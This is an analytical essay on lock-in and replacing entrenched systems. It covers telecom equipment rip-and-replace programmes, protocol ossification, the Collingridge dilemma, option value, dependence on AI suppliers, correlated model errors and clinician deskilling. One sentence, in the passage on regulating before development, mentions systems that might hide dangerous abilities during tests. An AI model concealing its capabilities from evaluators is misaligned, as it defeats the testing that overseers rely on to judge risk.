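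Outsiders cannot easily check whether operators have met each deadline. The regulator Ofcom monitors their progress but told a member of the public in April that it held no list of breaches. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) refers such questions to the responsible government department and warns that future requests may fall under a national security exception.

The United States promised to reimburse smaller operators but initially provided too little money. Congress supplied 1.9 billion dollars, while approved estimates totalled 4.98 billion. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved applications in July 2022, but Congress did not authorise the missing 3.08 billion until December 2024. According to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), most recipients then had one year, until 8 May 2026, to finish.

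Operators had completed 53 of 126 projects by June 2026, up from 13 the previous December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). The increase came after full funding and as the deadline approached, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Even with full funding, about 35% of recipients mentioned equipment delays in the latest round of 80 progress reports, 15% labour shortages, 15% bad weather and 11% permit or site-access problems. Neenan (2026) reports in *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions* that the FCC granted 26 extensions in May and four more in June.

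The European Union is considering a law that would give operators three years to remove equipment from high-risk suppliers. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of a mobile industry association, estimates the cost at up to 46 billion dollars, about three times what the European Commission had suggested (reported in Huang, 2026, *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear*). Much of the difference comes from what each estimate includes. The Commission's 10–13 billion euros covers only mobile networks, according to Telepolis' *Miliardy na wymianę chińskiego sprzętu. Operatorzy i analitycy spierają się o koszty*. The industry estimate for those networks alone is 16–22 billion euros, some 60–70% higher.

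The industry study was commissioned by seven groups of operators, which would have to pay for the replacement. Strand Consult, a consultancy, objects that the study assumes operators would replace the equipment suddenly, when they could exchange much of it during normal upgrades. It also says that replacement in Britain and Denmark cost much less than operators had forecast. A large estimate can be a bargaining position as well as a prediction, and the true cost depends heavily on how much time operators have to replace the equipment.

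### Using a protocol's flexibility to keep it

Engineers can make later replacement easier by designing a system with room for additions. An internet protocol may reserve space for new options and require software to ignore any option it does not recognise. But if nobody adds an option for years, software that breaks this rule appears to work and can spread widely. The first new option then causes failures, and users may blame the option. Engineers call this gradual loss of flexibility ossification.

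Faulty servers and network equipment made it hard to introduce a new version of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. TLS messages contain a version number, and a server that does not know the newest version is supposed to offer an older one. Some servers instead broke the connection, and some equipment between browsers and servers also mishandled unfamiliar versions. The designers of TLS 1.3, published in 2018, therefore left the old field set to version 1.2 and put the real version number elsewhere in the message.

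In RFC 8701, a technical document published in 2020, Google engineer David Benjamin described a technique for preventing such problems. It is called GREASE, for "Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility". A browser picks meaningless options at random from a reserved set and includes them in its messages. A correctly written server ignores them, but a faulty one fails at once, so its makers are likely to notice and correct the mistake before many people depend on the server.

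Sending random reserved values tests only whether software ignores values it does not recognize. It cannot show whether a new feature would work, and a careless programmer could make a server ignore the reserved values but still reject all other unfamiliar ones. RFC 9170 (2021), by Martin Thomson and Tommy Pauly, therefore recommends regularly using a protocol's real extension mechanisms as the best way to keep them working.

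IPv6 has a similar problem with extension headers, its own mechanism for additions. Huston explains that fast network equipment reads certain information from a fixed place in each packet. Extension headers move that information, so operators often find it easier to discard the packet. Regular use from the beginning might have exposed the problem sooner, but it could not have made the headers easy to process.

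### What a replacement needs

These cases suggest that a replacement is more likely to succeed when it has a working substitute, a credible date, compensation, continuity of service and someone with the power to coordinate it. A handful of well-known cases cannot show that all of these are necessary. Leaded petrol eventually disappeared without a common date, and Swedish drivers paid for their own switch to driving on the right.

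A substitute must benefit the people who are expected to adopt it. IPv6 worked, but its early users gained little from it. A substitute can also create a new dependence. GSMA Intelligence estimated that weaker competition could raise the cost of building European mobile networks by 24%, or by 42% if the largest remaining supplier made all the sales. Britain allowed operators to keep some Huawei equipment in their fixed broadband networks partly to keep them from relying on one supplier.

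A deadline must leave enough time for the work, and people must expect the authorities to enforce it. Suppose the government in the two-firm game announces a fine of 2 for staying. If firms think they have only a 50% chance of being fined, staying is worth −1 on average. A firm then moves if it thinks the other has more than a 20% chance of moving, compared with 40% without the fine. Repeated extensions make later deadlines less believable, but refusing every extension could leave rural customers without telephone service. The FCC tried to avoid both problems by requiring evidence that a delay was beyond the operator's control. It refused two requests in March 2026 and required operators that received extensions to report their progress in more detail.

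The power to coordinate matters most when each user's benefit depends on what others do. Sweden needed one authority for all its roads, while countries could give up leaded petrol one at a time. A telephone company can replace its own equipment without waiting for its competitors, as long as the new equipment can still connect to their networks. The British government's main contribution was therefore to make companies carry out an expensive replacement sooner than they otherwise would have.

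Compensation can be cheap when its purpose is to reassure firms. If the government promised to refund the loss of 2 to any firm that moved alone, neither firm would risk anything by moving, so both would probably move and the government would pay nothing. Compensation is more expensive when firms must buy new equipment even if everyone moves. An underfunded promise may then cause delay, because small operators cannot be sure of recovering their costs if they start work.

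Replacing a system without interrupting service usually means running the old and new systems side by side for a time. Telephone users need this overlap, as do people who rely on an AI model that its developer plans to withdraw. But the overlap also makes it easier to postpone retiring the old system. American filling stations sold both leaded and unleaded petrol for about twenty years, while regulators reduced the amount of lead allowed and finally banned it. Networks can run IPv4 and IPv6 together indefinitely, because nobody has the authority to turn IPv4 off.

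## The problem of acting before the effects are known

Leaded petrol would have been easier to stop in the 1920s, when few cars used it, than in 2002, when the UN began its campaign. But in the 1920s there was less evidence of its harm. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change it, but they do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, "control has become costly and slow".

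Collingridge used the car as an example, according to *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996). In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Today the pollution is easy to measure, but changing cars means also changing the many things that depend on them. Winner's advice to examine a new technology as carefully as a new law is hard to follow because of the first half of the dilemma, since early on there is little to examine.

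*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with some forty years of experience and finds many cases of successful control, which the dilemma, taken literally, would make impossible. A new machine may pose a familiar risk, such as smoke from burning fuel, which regulators already know how to measure and limit. Nuclear power and aviation can fail in ways that are hard to predict, but they have skilled operators and several layers of protection. Control has been harder when a technology causes harm in a new way, when the harm depends on how people respond to it, or when the technology is a loosely defined capability with many uses.

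Some effects of AI are easier to predict than others. Before a data centre opens, engineers can estimate how much electricity it will use, but they have no comparable way to estimate how well a benefits office will judge claims after relying on a model for ten years.

### Decisions that are easy to correct

Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Collingridge thought mistakes were unavoidable. He looked for ways to make them less damaging and did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, observe that later writers often cite the dilemma but neglect much of this advice.

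He advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A mistake should be quick and cheap to discover, and the damage should be small and quick to repair. He regarded this as equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control, and to keeping future options open. He also favoured technologies that tolerate error, where a wrong choice makes little difference to the final result.

For example, an electricity company may need 1,000 megawatts of new capacity. One large power station would cost $1 billion. Ten small ones would cost $110 million each, or $1.1 billion in total, but the company could stop building if demand grew less than expected. If it needed only four, it would spend $440 million. The small stations are cheaper on average if the chance of needing only four is above about 15%. Collingridge accepted that flexibility often costs more at the outset, since large plants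 can produce more cheaply if the forecast is right.

Collingridge also warned that forecasts can appear to confirm themselves. Planners build extra power stations in case demand rises, customers get used to the plentiful supply, and demand does rise. Experts may also miss mistakes when a few of them dominate a subject. Genus and Stirling give the example of Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Collingridge thought it better for experts to disagree openly.

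Croy objects that nobody can tell early on how much flexibility is worth having. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution, they could not estimate the cost of monitoring it either. The mistakes they were preparing for might also have been trivial. Croy therefore recommends developing several versions of a technology, at least some of them easy to correct, and relying more on predictions as experience accumulates.

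This objection is stronger against Collingridge's claim that people can choose without any prediction than against his advice. A developer can know that it won't be able to recall a model's published parameters even if it doesn't know what harm they might do. But it can't decide how much to spend on being able to recall them without some estimate of that harm. If being able to reverse a decision would reduce a loss by 250, that ability is worth 50 when the chance of needing it is 20%, but only 2.5 when the chance is 1%.

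### The value of keeping an option open

Economists had already studied a similar problem. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered irreversible land development. An owner who clears a forest now may learn too late that it contained valuable species, while an owner who waits can still clear it next year. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, describe the advantage of waiting as a premium on actions that preserve flexibility.

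Economists call the value of this flexibility quasi-option value. It exists only if the owner might learn something and could act on it. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) explain that Arrow, Fisher and Henry established the case for delay when choices are all-or-nothing and when benefits rise in proportion to the investment. Other economists found exceptions when these conditions do not hold, but Narain and colleagues think the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

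Suppose a public body is considering an AI system that has an 80% chance of bringing benefits worth 100 and a 20% chance of doing harm worth 300. If the body waits, it will learn which outcome to expect but lose 15 of the benefit. It could also adopt the system now but keep a way to abandon it, such as trained staff and a working older system, which would limit the loss to 50.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
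|---|---|---|
| Adopt irreversibly | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 | 20 |
| Wait for the answer | 0.8 × 85 | 68 |
| Adopt with an exit | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 | 70 |

Waiting is worth 68, which is 48 more than adopting irreversibly, and it would still be better unless the delay reduced the benefit by more than 75. Adopting with an exit is slightly better than waiting. If the exit limits the loss to *L*, adopting is worth 80 − 0.2*L*, which is more than 68 as long as *L* is below 60.

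The premium can be small compared with other uncertainties. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to other countries. Similarly, if the possible harm in the example were 50 instead of 300, the public body should adopt the system at once, even without an exit.

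### When the exit does not work

These results depend on when the harm appears and how much it costs to leave by then. If waiting reveals nothing, the public body just adopts the system later. If it then has no exit, the expected value of adopting late is 0.8 × 85 − 0.2 × 300, or 8.

| Situation | Adopt irreversibly | Wait | Adopt with an exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as assumed | 20 | 68 | 70 |
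| Leaving has become harder, and the loss is 100 | 20 | 68 | 60 |
| The harm appears only when the system is in use | 20 | 8 | 70 |
| The harm appears too late for anyone to avoid it | 20 | 8 | 20 |

When waiting would give a clear answer, the exit must also be very reliable to justify adopting early. If the exit worked 90% of the time and the full loss of 300 occurred otherwise, adopting early would be worth 65. The exit would have to work more than 96% of the time for adopting early to be better than waiting.

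Exit costs can grow with use, because an organisation dismisses staff and connects other systems to the new one. Suppose the total loss from leaving is 20 at first and rises by 10 every three months. A public body that leaves after a year loses 60, and would have done as well to wait. If the harm took two years to appear, the loss would be 100. A body that adopts a system early therefore needs to keep checking whether it can still leave.

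Some of the harm happens before anyone leaves the new system. A benefits office that wrongly refused a claim can later pay the money it owed, but it cannot undo an eviction that followed. The loss of 50 must include this damage as well as the cost of returning to the old system.

Stopping the cause of a harm may not be enough to restore what was there before. Fisher and Hanemann describe lakes where pollution encourages algae and drives out trout. When the pollution stops, the algae can persist for years, and the trout may never return if another species has taken their place. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because nobody can go back in time. It is more useful to ask how much people could restore, and how soon. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* distinguishes effects that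 fade once people stop causing them from effects that someone must reverse.

### Who gains and who loses

The example assumes that the public body receives all the benefits and suffers all the harm. In practice, a benefits office may save money while its mistakes harm claimants. If the office counted only its own savings, adopting the system irreversibly would be worth 80 to it, more than waiting and the same as adopting with an exit, so it would have no reason to pay for the exit.

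Collingridge wanted people who are usually left out to take part in decisions about technology. Genus and Stirling's main criticism is that he did not explain how to identify everyone affected or how to give them real influence over more powerful groups. They think later work on responsible innovation has struggled with the same questions. In their view, responsibility should include being accountable to the public and allowing open disagreement, as well as trying to anticipate harm.

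Collingridge suggested that interest groups should share power and each have a veto. This would help protect claimants from a harmful system, but it could also block useful ones, and a veto over withdrawal could keep a harmful system running. Vetoes therefore fit his advice better when they apply to starting a system than to stopping one.

Genus and Stirling also ask whether small, reversible steps are adequate for urgent problems such as climate change. Many small steps can add up to a large change, but they may take too long.

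### The case against delay

Waiting can do irreversible harm too. If a hospital delays buying a system that detects cancers earlier, it can still buy the system next year, but it cannot treat this year's patients sooner. Fisher and Hanemann make the same point about pollution, where failing to act can cause irreversible damage.

*The deferral trap*, a paper on how institutions adopt AI, accepts that AI systems can be dangerous but disputes the assumption that waiting is safe. It argues that the risks of delay compound, which might happen if staff fall further behind in learning to use AI or if competitors use their experience to improve faster. In the paper's example, if each year of delay lost 15 units of the benefit, waiting would be better than irreversible adoption for up to five years. If the yearly loss started at 15 and grew by half each year, waiting would be better for only about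 three years.

But the losses from delay do not always grow over time. A late adopter may get a cheaper system with fewer faults and learn from other people's experience. Whether the losses compound probably depends on the task, and the case for haste is weaker where an organisation can easily hire or train people later.

Delay can also prevent learning. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises the economist Joshua Gans's argument that some effects, such as whether AI will replace workers, are hard to assess without real use. Slowing adoption then makes little sense if people can fix or withdraw the system later, but if they cannot, learning from use may come too late. Gans (2024) also cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. This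 shows that legal uncertainty can discourage invention, but patent counts do not measure how many useful or harmful products patients missed.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* also starts from the fact that some dangers appear only in use, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that governments should decide which systems are too risky to develop at all. The disagreement is largely about reversibility. Gans's argument suits a drafting tool that a company can switch off, while the Centre is concerned with systems that someone might steal or that might hide dangerous abilities during tests.

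Gradual adoption is a compromise between waiting and adopting everywhere at once. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a technology whose risks society learns about over time, and finds that adoption should start slowly and then accelerate. In the model, firms adopt too quickly when they do not bear all the damage. According to a later summary of the paper, if the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly.

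A gradual start must still be large enough to reveal the harm. Suppose an AI system makes a serious mistake in one benefits claim in 1,000. A trial with 300 claims would have about a 26% chance of including such a mistake, while a trial with 3,000 would have about a 95% chance. Someone would also have to recognise the mistake. A larger trial would do little to reveal harm that takes years to develop, such as the gradual loss of caseworkers' skills.

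Countries could learn from one another by adopting AI at different times. Shen argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* that rivalry makes this harder, because governments increasingly treat AI as a national security issue and restrict trade, investment and data. A government that fears falling behind may also be reluctant to wait for another country's results.

### How fast AI is spreading

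The dilemma would be less serious if AI spread slowly enough for people to correct mistakes along the way. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that it probably will. They distinguish improving AI methods from turning those methods into products, which is slower, and from adopting the products, which is slower still. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners first had to reorganise production. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays in adopting AI, particularly where mistakes would be dangerous.

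A survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it infrequently, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

Use has since grown quickly. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who ran the survey, estimate that the share of work hours spent using generative AI rose from 4.1% in November 2024 to 5.7% in August 2025. The share grew by nearly two-fifths in nine months, but it still amounts to only a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chatbot had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025, less than three years after its release. More than 70% of their messages were unrelated to work.

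These figures count against the idea that AI must spread as slowly as electricity did. A company can start using a chatbot without rebuilding anything. But the figures do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about organisations, because asking a chatbot for help with a letter is a much smaller change than giving it responsibility for benefits claims. Hours of use may also become a poorer measure as agents do more work without a person using them.

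Part of the dispute comes from treating access, use and dependence as if they grew at the same speed.

| | What it measures | How it can grow |
|---|---|---|
| Access | How many people could use a system | Within days, if a supplier adds it to a program they already have |
| Use | How often they use it, and for what | Over months or years, as people find tasks that it does well |
| Dependence | What they would lose if it stopped | Slowly as skills fade, or suddenly when an organisation removes the alternative |

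Access is the weakest evidence of lock-in because people may never use a system available to them, as with the biologists who never signed on to the Worm Community System. Heavy use is better evidence, but someone who talks to a chatbot every evening might switch to another the next day. A benefits office might use a model for only a minute per claim but be unable to process claims without it because it has dismissed the staff who used to check them.

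Narayanan and Kapoor's case for correction is strongest while organisations that use AI still have people and systems that could do the work without it. Average figures can hide places where this is no longer true. If 95 benefits offices kept their caseworkers and five did not, the average office would still look able to manage without the model, but the five would have nobody to assess claims if they stopped using it.

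## What ties users to AI systems

A benefits office without caseworkers depends on AI, whichever model it uses. Other organisations depend only on one model or its supplier, and could carry on with a replacement if they had time to install it. The time and money they would need depend on ties that form during ordinary use, often without anyone deciding to create them.

### How the ties form

Developers adjust a model's prompt, the written instructions it is given, until the answers suit them, and then build other software and office routines around those answers. An insurer might have a model mark each claim "pay", "refuse" or "unsure", and have staff check the unsure ones. If a new model is just as accurate but marks 10% of claims as unsure instead of 5%, an insurer with 1,000 claims a day has 50 more to check, which adds 25 hours of work a day if each check takes half an hour.

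Switching to another supplier's model can take very little technical work. Tech Trenches, a blog by a developer whose firm builds document-search systems, describes it as changing one line in a settings file and then running a new round of tests. The tests are necessary because two models can accept the same requests and still behave differently. An organisation that has never recorded what good answers look like must do so before it can test. Behaviour can also change when an organisation stays with one supplier, because the supplier may update its model. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites research on AI shopping agents in which model updates substantially shifted the market shares of the products the agents chose.

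A document index is harder to move because it depends on the embedding model used to build it. To search a large collection by meaning, software uses an embedding model to turn each passage into a long list of numbers. Passages about similar things get similar lists, so the software can turn a question into numbers too and look for the closest match. Each embedding model assigns the numbers differently.

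In a simplified example, an old model represents each text as two numbers. It gives a passage on pensions (0.9, 0.1), a passage on parking (0.1, 0.9) and a question about pensions (0.8, 0.2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the question a similarity of 0.74 with the pensions passage and 0.26 with the parking passage, so the search returns the pensions passage. A new model might use the two positions the other way round and give the same question (0.2, 0.8). Its scores against the old passage numbers are then reversed, and the search returns the parking passage without any error message.

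The reliable remedy is to process every document again with the new model, rebuild the index and test the search. In April 2026 OpenAI announced by mistake that it would shut down a widely used embedding model, and corrected the announcement the same day. By then the developer at Tech Trenches had begun to work out what the change would involve for dozens of clients, and estimated weeks of work and tens of thousands of dollars. Most of the expense is the labour of rebuilding and testing. Running ten million documents of 1,000 tokens each (tokens are the short pieces of text that models process) through a model would cost only 200 dollars at two cents per million tokens. An organisation that has kept its original documents can at least do the rebuilding and testing itself.

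Chat services can also store a user's past conversations and draw on them in later answers. Someone who has spent a year explaining her work to one assistant would have to explain much of it again to another. Michael Garland, a government procurement lawyer, writes in a 2026 opinion article that the text of chats and documents moves easily between suppliers, but that custom agents and fine-tuned models, which a customer has trained further on its own examples, do not. He is right about models that run only on their developers' terms, but a customer who fine-tunes an open-weight model can move it to another host and can use the same examples to train a different model. Garland also expects officials to grow fond of particular assistants, as many users did of OpenAI's GPT-4o, though he gives no evidence that this has affected government purchases.

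Security certification ties users to suppliers that have already passed a review. In the United States, the FedRAMP programme assesses cloud services so that federal agencies can rely on a common review instead of each starting from scratch. An agency can adopt an approved service fairly quickly, but it has to wait to use a better model from an unapproved company. The agency can do little to speed up approval, because the new supplier and the reviewers do most of the work.

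Large customers often get a discount from a cloud company by promising to spend a certain amount, and this can make switching to a lower-priced rival more expensive. Suppose a firm has promised to spend 1 million dollars this year but needs only 700,000 dollars' worth of services. It can buy a model service priced at 200,000 from the same company at no extra cost, since it owes the money anyway. Buying an equivalent service from a rival cloud at half the price would add 100,000 dollars to its bills. The firm can wait for the contract to end or see whether its current cloud sells the model it wants. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, report that Amazon's and Google's clouds offered Anthropic's models during most of 2025, while Microsoft's offered OpenAI's. Microsoft later added Anthropic's.

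| Tie | Changing to another model from the same supplier | Changing supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and workflows | Test again and adjust | Test again and adjust, and perhaps connect to a new interface |
| Document index | Rebuild only if the embedding model changes | Rebuild, or keep using the old supplier for search |
| Stored history | Usually stays where it is | Export the text and recreate custom assistants |
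| Security certification | Often still valid, subject to a check | The new supplier needs its own |
| Cloud contract | No change | No change if the same cloud sells the new model |

### One dollar per agency

Very low prices can attract customers before they know what leaving would cost. In April 2025 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, launched OneGov, a programme that seeks discounts by treating the government as a single customer. GSA (2025) announced an agreement for ChatGPT that August, and agreements for Claude and Gemini followed the same month. ChatGPT and Claude cost one dollar per agency, and Gemini cost 47 cents under an offer that GSA said was valid through 2026.

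By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI through OneGov. According to GovExec's *OneGov AI deals are now reaching millions of federal users, GSA says* (2026), an official told a conference that these orders had given about 3.4 million people across government access to the technology. That figure includes people who have access but may not use it. Garland points out that it slightly exceeds the estimated size of the federal workforce, so it may count some people twice. GovExec reports that only several thousand federal employees had used USAi, a separate platform for trying out AI that GSA had opened to every federal agency.

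Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the US Air Force, filed protests against the OneGov deals with the Government Accountability Office, which hears complaints about federal contracts. He said the deals were "100% designed to get people locked in". Chaillan had a commercial interest, because he founded a company that sells agencies access to models from several suppliers. The office dismissed his protests in December 2025 because it lacked jurisdiction, so it did not rule on lock-in.

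The dispute is largely about application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. The cheap offers generally covered the suppliers' own chat products but not APIs. With APIs, an agency could give staff its own chat page and route each request to whichever company's model it chose. Without them, staff work inside each supplier's product, and their histories and custom assistants build up there.

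But APIs can also increase dependence. An agency whose staff only use a chat page has little software to rewrite when it leaves its provider. If it has used an API to build a model into its payment system, it has much more to test and replace, unless it designed the system to work with several models. Chaillan's argument is strongest for agencies with the engineers to build and maintain such a system. An agency without them might find the chat product easier to leave.

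The introductory prices are already giving way to ordinary charges. Under an agreement that GSA expected to take effect in October 2026, agencies pay half the usual price for OpenAI's models, and their bills rise with the amount of text they process. There is no minimum order, so an agency can stop at any time, but the discount lasts only 27 months. GSA credits its AI agreements with saving about $1.4 billion, or some $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees it counts as having access. Agencies would probably not have bought so much at full price, but the figure gives a rough idea of what universal access could cost once the discounts end.

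Garland warns that these deals could come to resemble the Department of Veterans Affairs' contract for Microsoft software, which costs $930 million a year. The price alone does not show that the department is locked in, because it may be getting good value. Establishing lock-in would also require knowing what a competitor would charge and how much switching would cost.

A British case better shows how a free offer can develop, although the product was a data system, not a language model. Tech Trenches recounts that in March 2022 Palantir, an American software company, offered, free of charge, to run the system for housing Ukrainian refugees, and had it working in nine days. Six months later the government began paying, first under a £4.5 million contract and then under one for £5.5 million. By September 2025, about three and a half years after the offer, the government had replaced it with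 its own system, which reportedly saves millions a year.

### How often users switch

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers a common interface to hundreds of models. Between January and April 2025, new models there gained users rapidly, and their use levelled off within a few weeks. This suggests that users were not very strongly tied to each model, since very strong ties would have made it hard for new models to attract them. Four popular applications in the study each used a mixture of models.

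Demirer and colleagues followed the same marketplace through the rest of 2025. The leading model usually led for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point. None of the ten most used models in December had been on sale in February. In a 2026 journal version, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis again report frequent changes among the leaders.

These findings count strongly against lock-in to a single model, at least for OpenRouter's customers. But those customers had chosen a service that exists to make switching easy, and many of them were programmers. A hospital with a certified system and a three-year contract might behave differently.

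Some customers also switched models without leaving their supplier. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rival companies' models hardly changed.

Demirer and colleagues also found that, among firms using models through Microsoft's cloud, Azure, the share using more than one in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% two years later. Most firms with several models still did more than 90% of their work with one of them, which the researchers interpret as experimentation. Almost all the widely used models on Azure came from OpenAI at the time, so a firm could use several and still have only one supplier.

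Fradkin was puzzled that demand for some models persisted when switching seemed easy. In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 3 dollars per million input tokens and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost 1.25. Gemini also scored 72.9% on a coding test, compared with 60.4% for Claude in its ordinary mode. Yet OpenRouter's customers used Claude more. They may have valued qualities that the test did not measure, or used tools that worked better with Claude.

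For small customers, the saving may also have been too small to justify switching. A firm that sent 100 million tokens a month would save 175 dollars a month by moving from Claude to Gemini. If retesting its software cost 5,000 dollars, the firm would take more than two years to recover the money, by which time both models would probably be obsolete. A firm that sent 10 billion tokens a month would recover the same amount in about nine days.

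Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, but had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's traffic in December 2025. Demirer and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, neither of which requires lock-in. The tests may miss real differences in ability, or customers may worry about privacy and support.

### When a second supplier is not a backup

An organisation may buy from several companies and still depend on one model. Its drafting tool, customer-service chatbot and programming assistant could come from three software firms that all use the same model. If the model's developer has a failure, all three products may stop working at the same time.

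Two different models can also fail together if they run in the same data centres. If two services are each unavailable 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will be down together for less than an hour a year. But if half of each service's downtime comes from a cloud they share, both will be down for about 44 hours. A single government order could also stop two American suppliers, as Tech Trenches points out. A second supplier is more useful when the problem is limited to one company, as when the Pentagon removed Claude.

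Backups can also share errors of judgement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. In a larger collection of 349 models, where questions had more answers to choose from, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

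Models from the same company shared errors more often, but buying from different companies did not eliminate the problem. In the set of 71 models, having the same developer raised the matching rate by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. An organisation that picks the two most accurate models on the market may therefore get two that make similar mistakes. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* attributes the similarities between leading models to overlapping training text, similar designs and related methods of training them to behave as their developers want.

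This matters when an organisation uses one model to check another. Suppose two models are both wrong on 50 of 1,000 such questions, and staff look only at questions on which the models disagree. Staff would miss about 17 of those 50 mistakes if the models chose their wrong answers at random, but 30 at the 60% rate.

The true rate of shared error may be somewhat lower. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will appear to have made the same mistake. This would affect the most accurate models most, because a larger share of their apparent mistakes would come from errors in the official answers. There are also many more ways to be wrong in everyday work than on a multiple-choice question.

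In a test closer to everyday work, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. With 20 firms hiring for the same job, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people independently at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and 20 human recruiters might also have rejected them. But an applicant whom the models underrate has less chance of getting an interview by applying to another firm.

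### Managing without AI

If every available model fails, or all of them make the same mistake, people have to do the work themselves, and they may have lost some of the skill by then. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works.

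*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software's introduction with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years of experience on average.

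A fall of this size is unlikely to be chance alone (*p* = 0.009), but AI may not have caused all of it. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would make adenomas rarer, but more of them were men, who have adenomas more often. The study still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that other differences between the patients probably remained. She also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search most carefully. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also thought other factors might have affected the result. Workload is one possibility, since the study includes 1,382 examinations from the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795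 from the first.

The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall. Doctors found an average of 0.062 per examination before the software arrived and 0.063 afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation and treats the finding as an early signal. Its search found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

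A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted the colonoscopies that found a polyp, or growth, at least 5 millimetres across.

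| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first phase and the last. This weakens the case that AI quickly damages skill, but does not refute it. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors had AI on some days and not on others, and may have searched less carefully on the days without it. The Norwegian doctors knew the AI was gone, and may have returned to their old habits.

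Even if the Polish result is right, a hospital could still gain from the software overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If the rate rose by 8.1 points with AI and fell by 6 without it, patients would be better off on average as long as doctors used AI in more than about 43% of examinations. However, some doctors in those trials may already have been used to AI, which would have lowered their detection rate without it and exaggerated the software's benefit.

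Zhou's own hospital shows that giving up an AI system can be easy at an early stage. It tried one for three months, saw no clear improvement and did not continue. Its doctors had been doing the examinations all along, so the hospital did not have to replace anyone.

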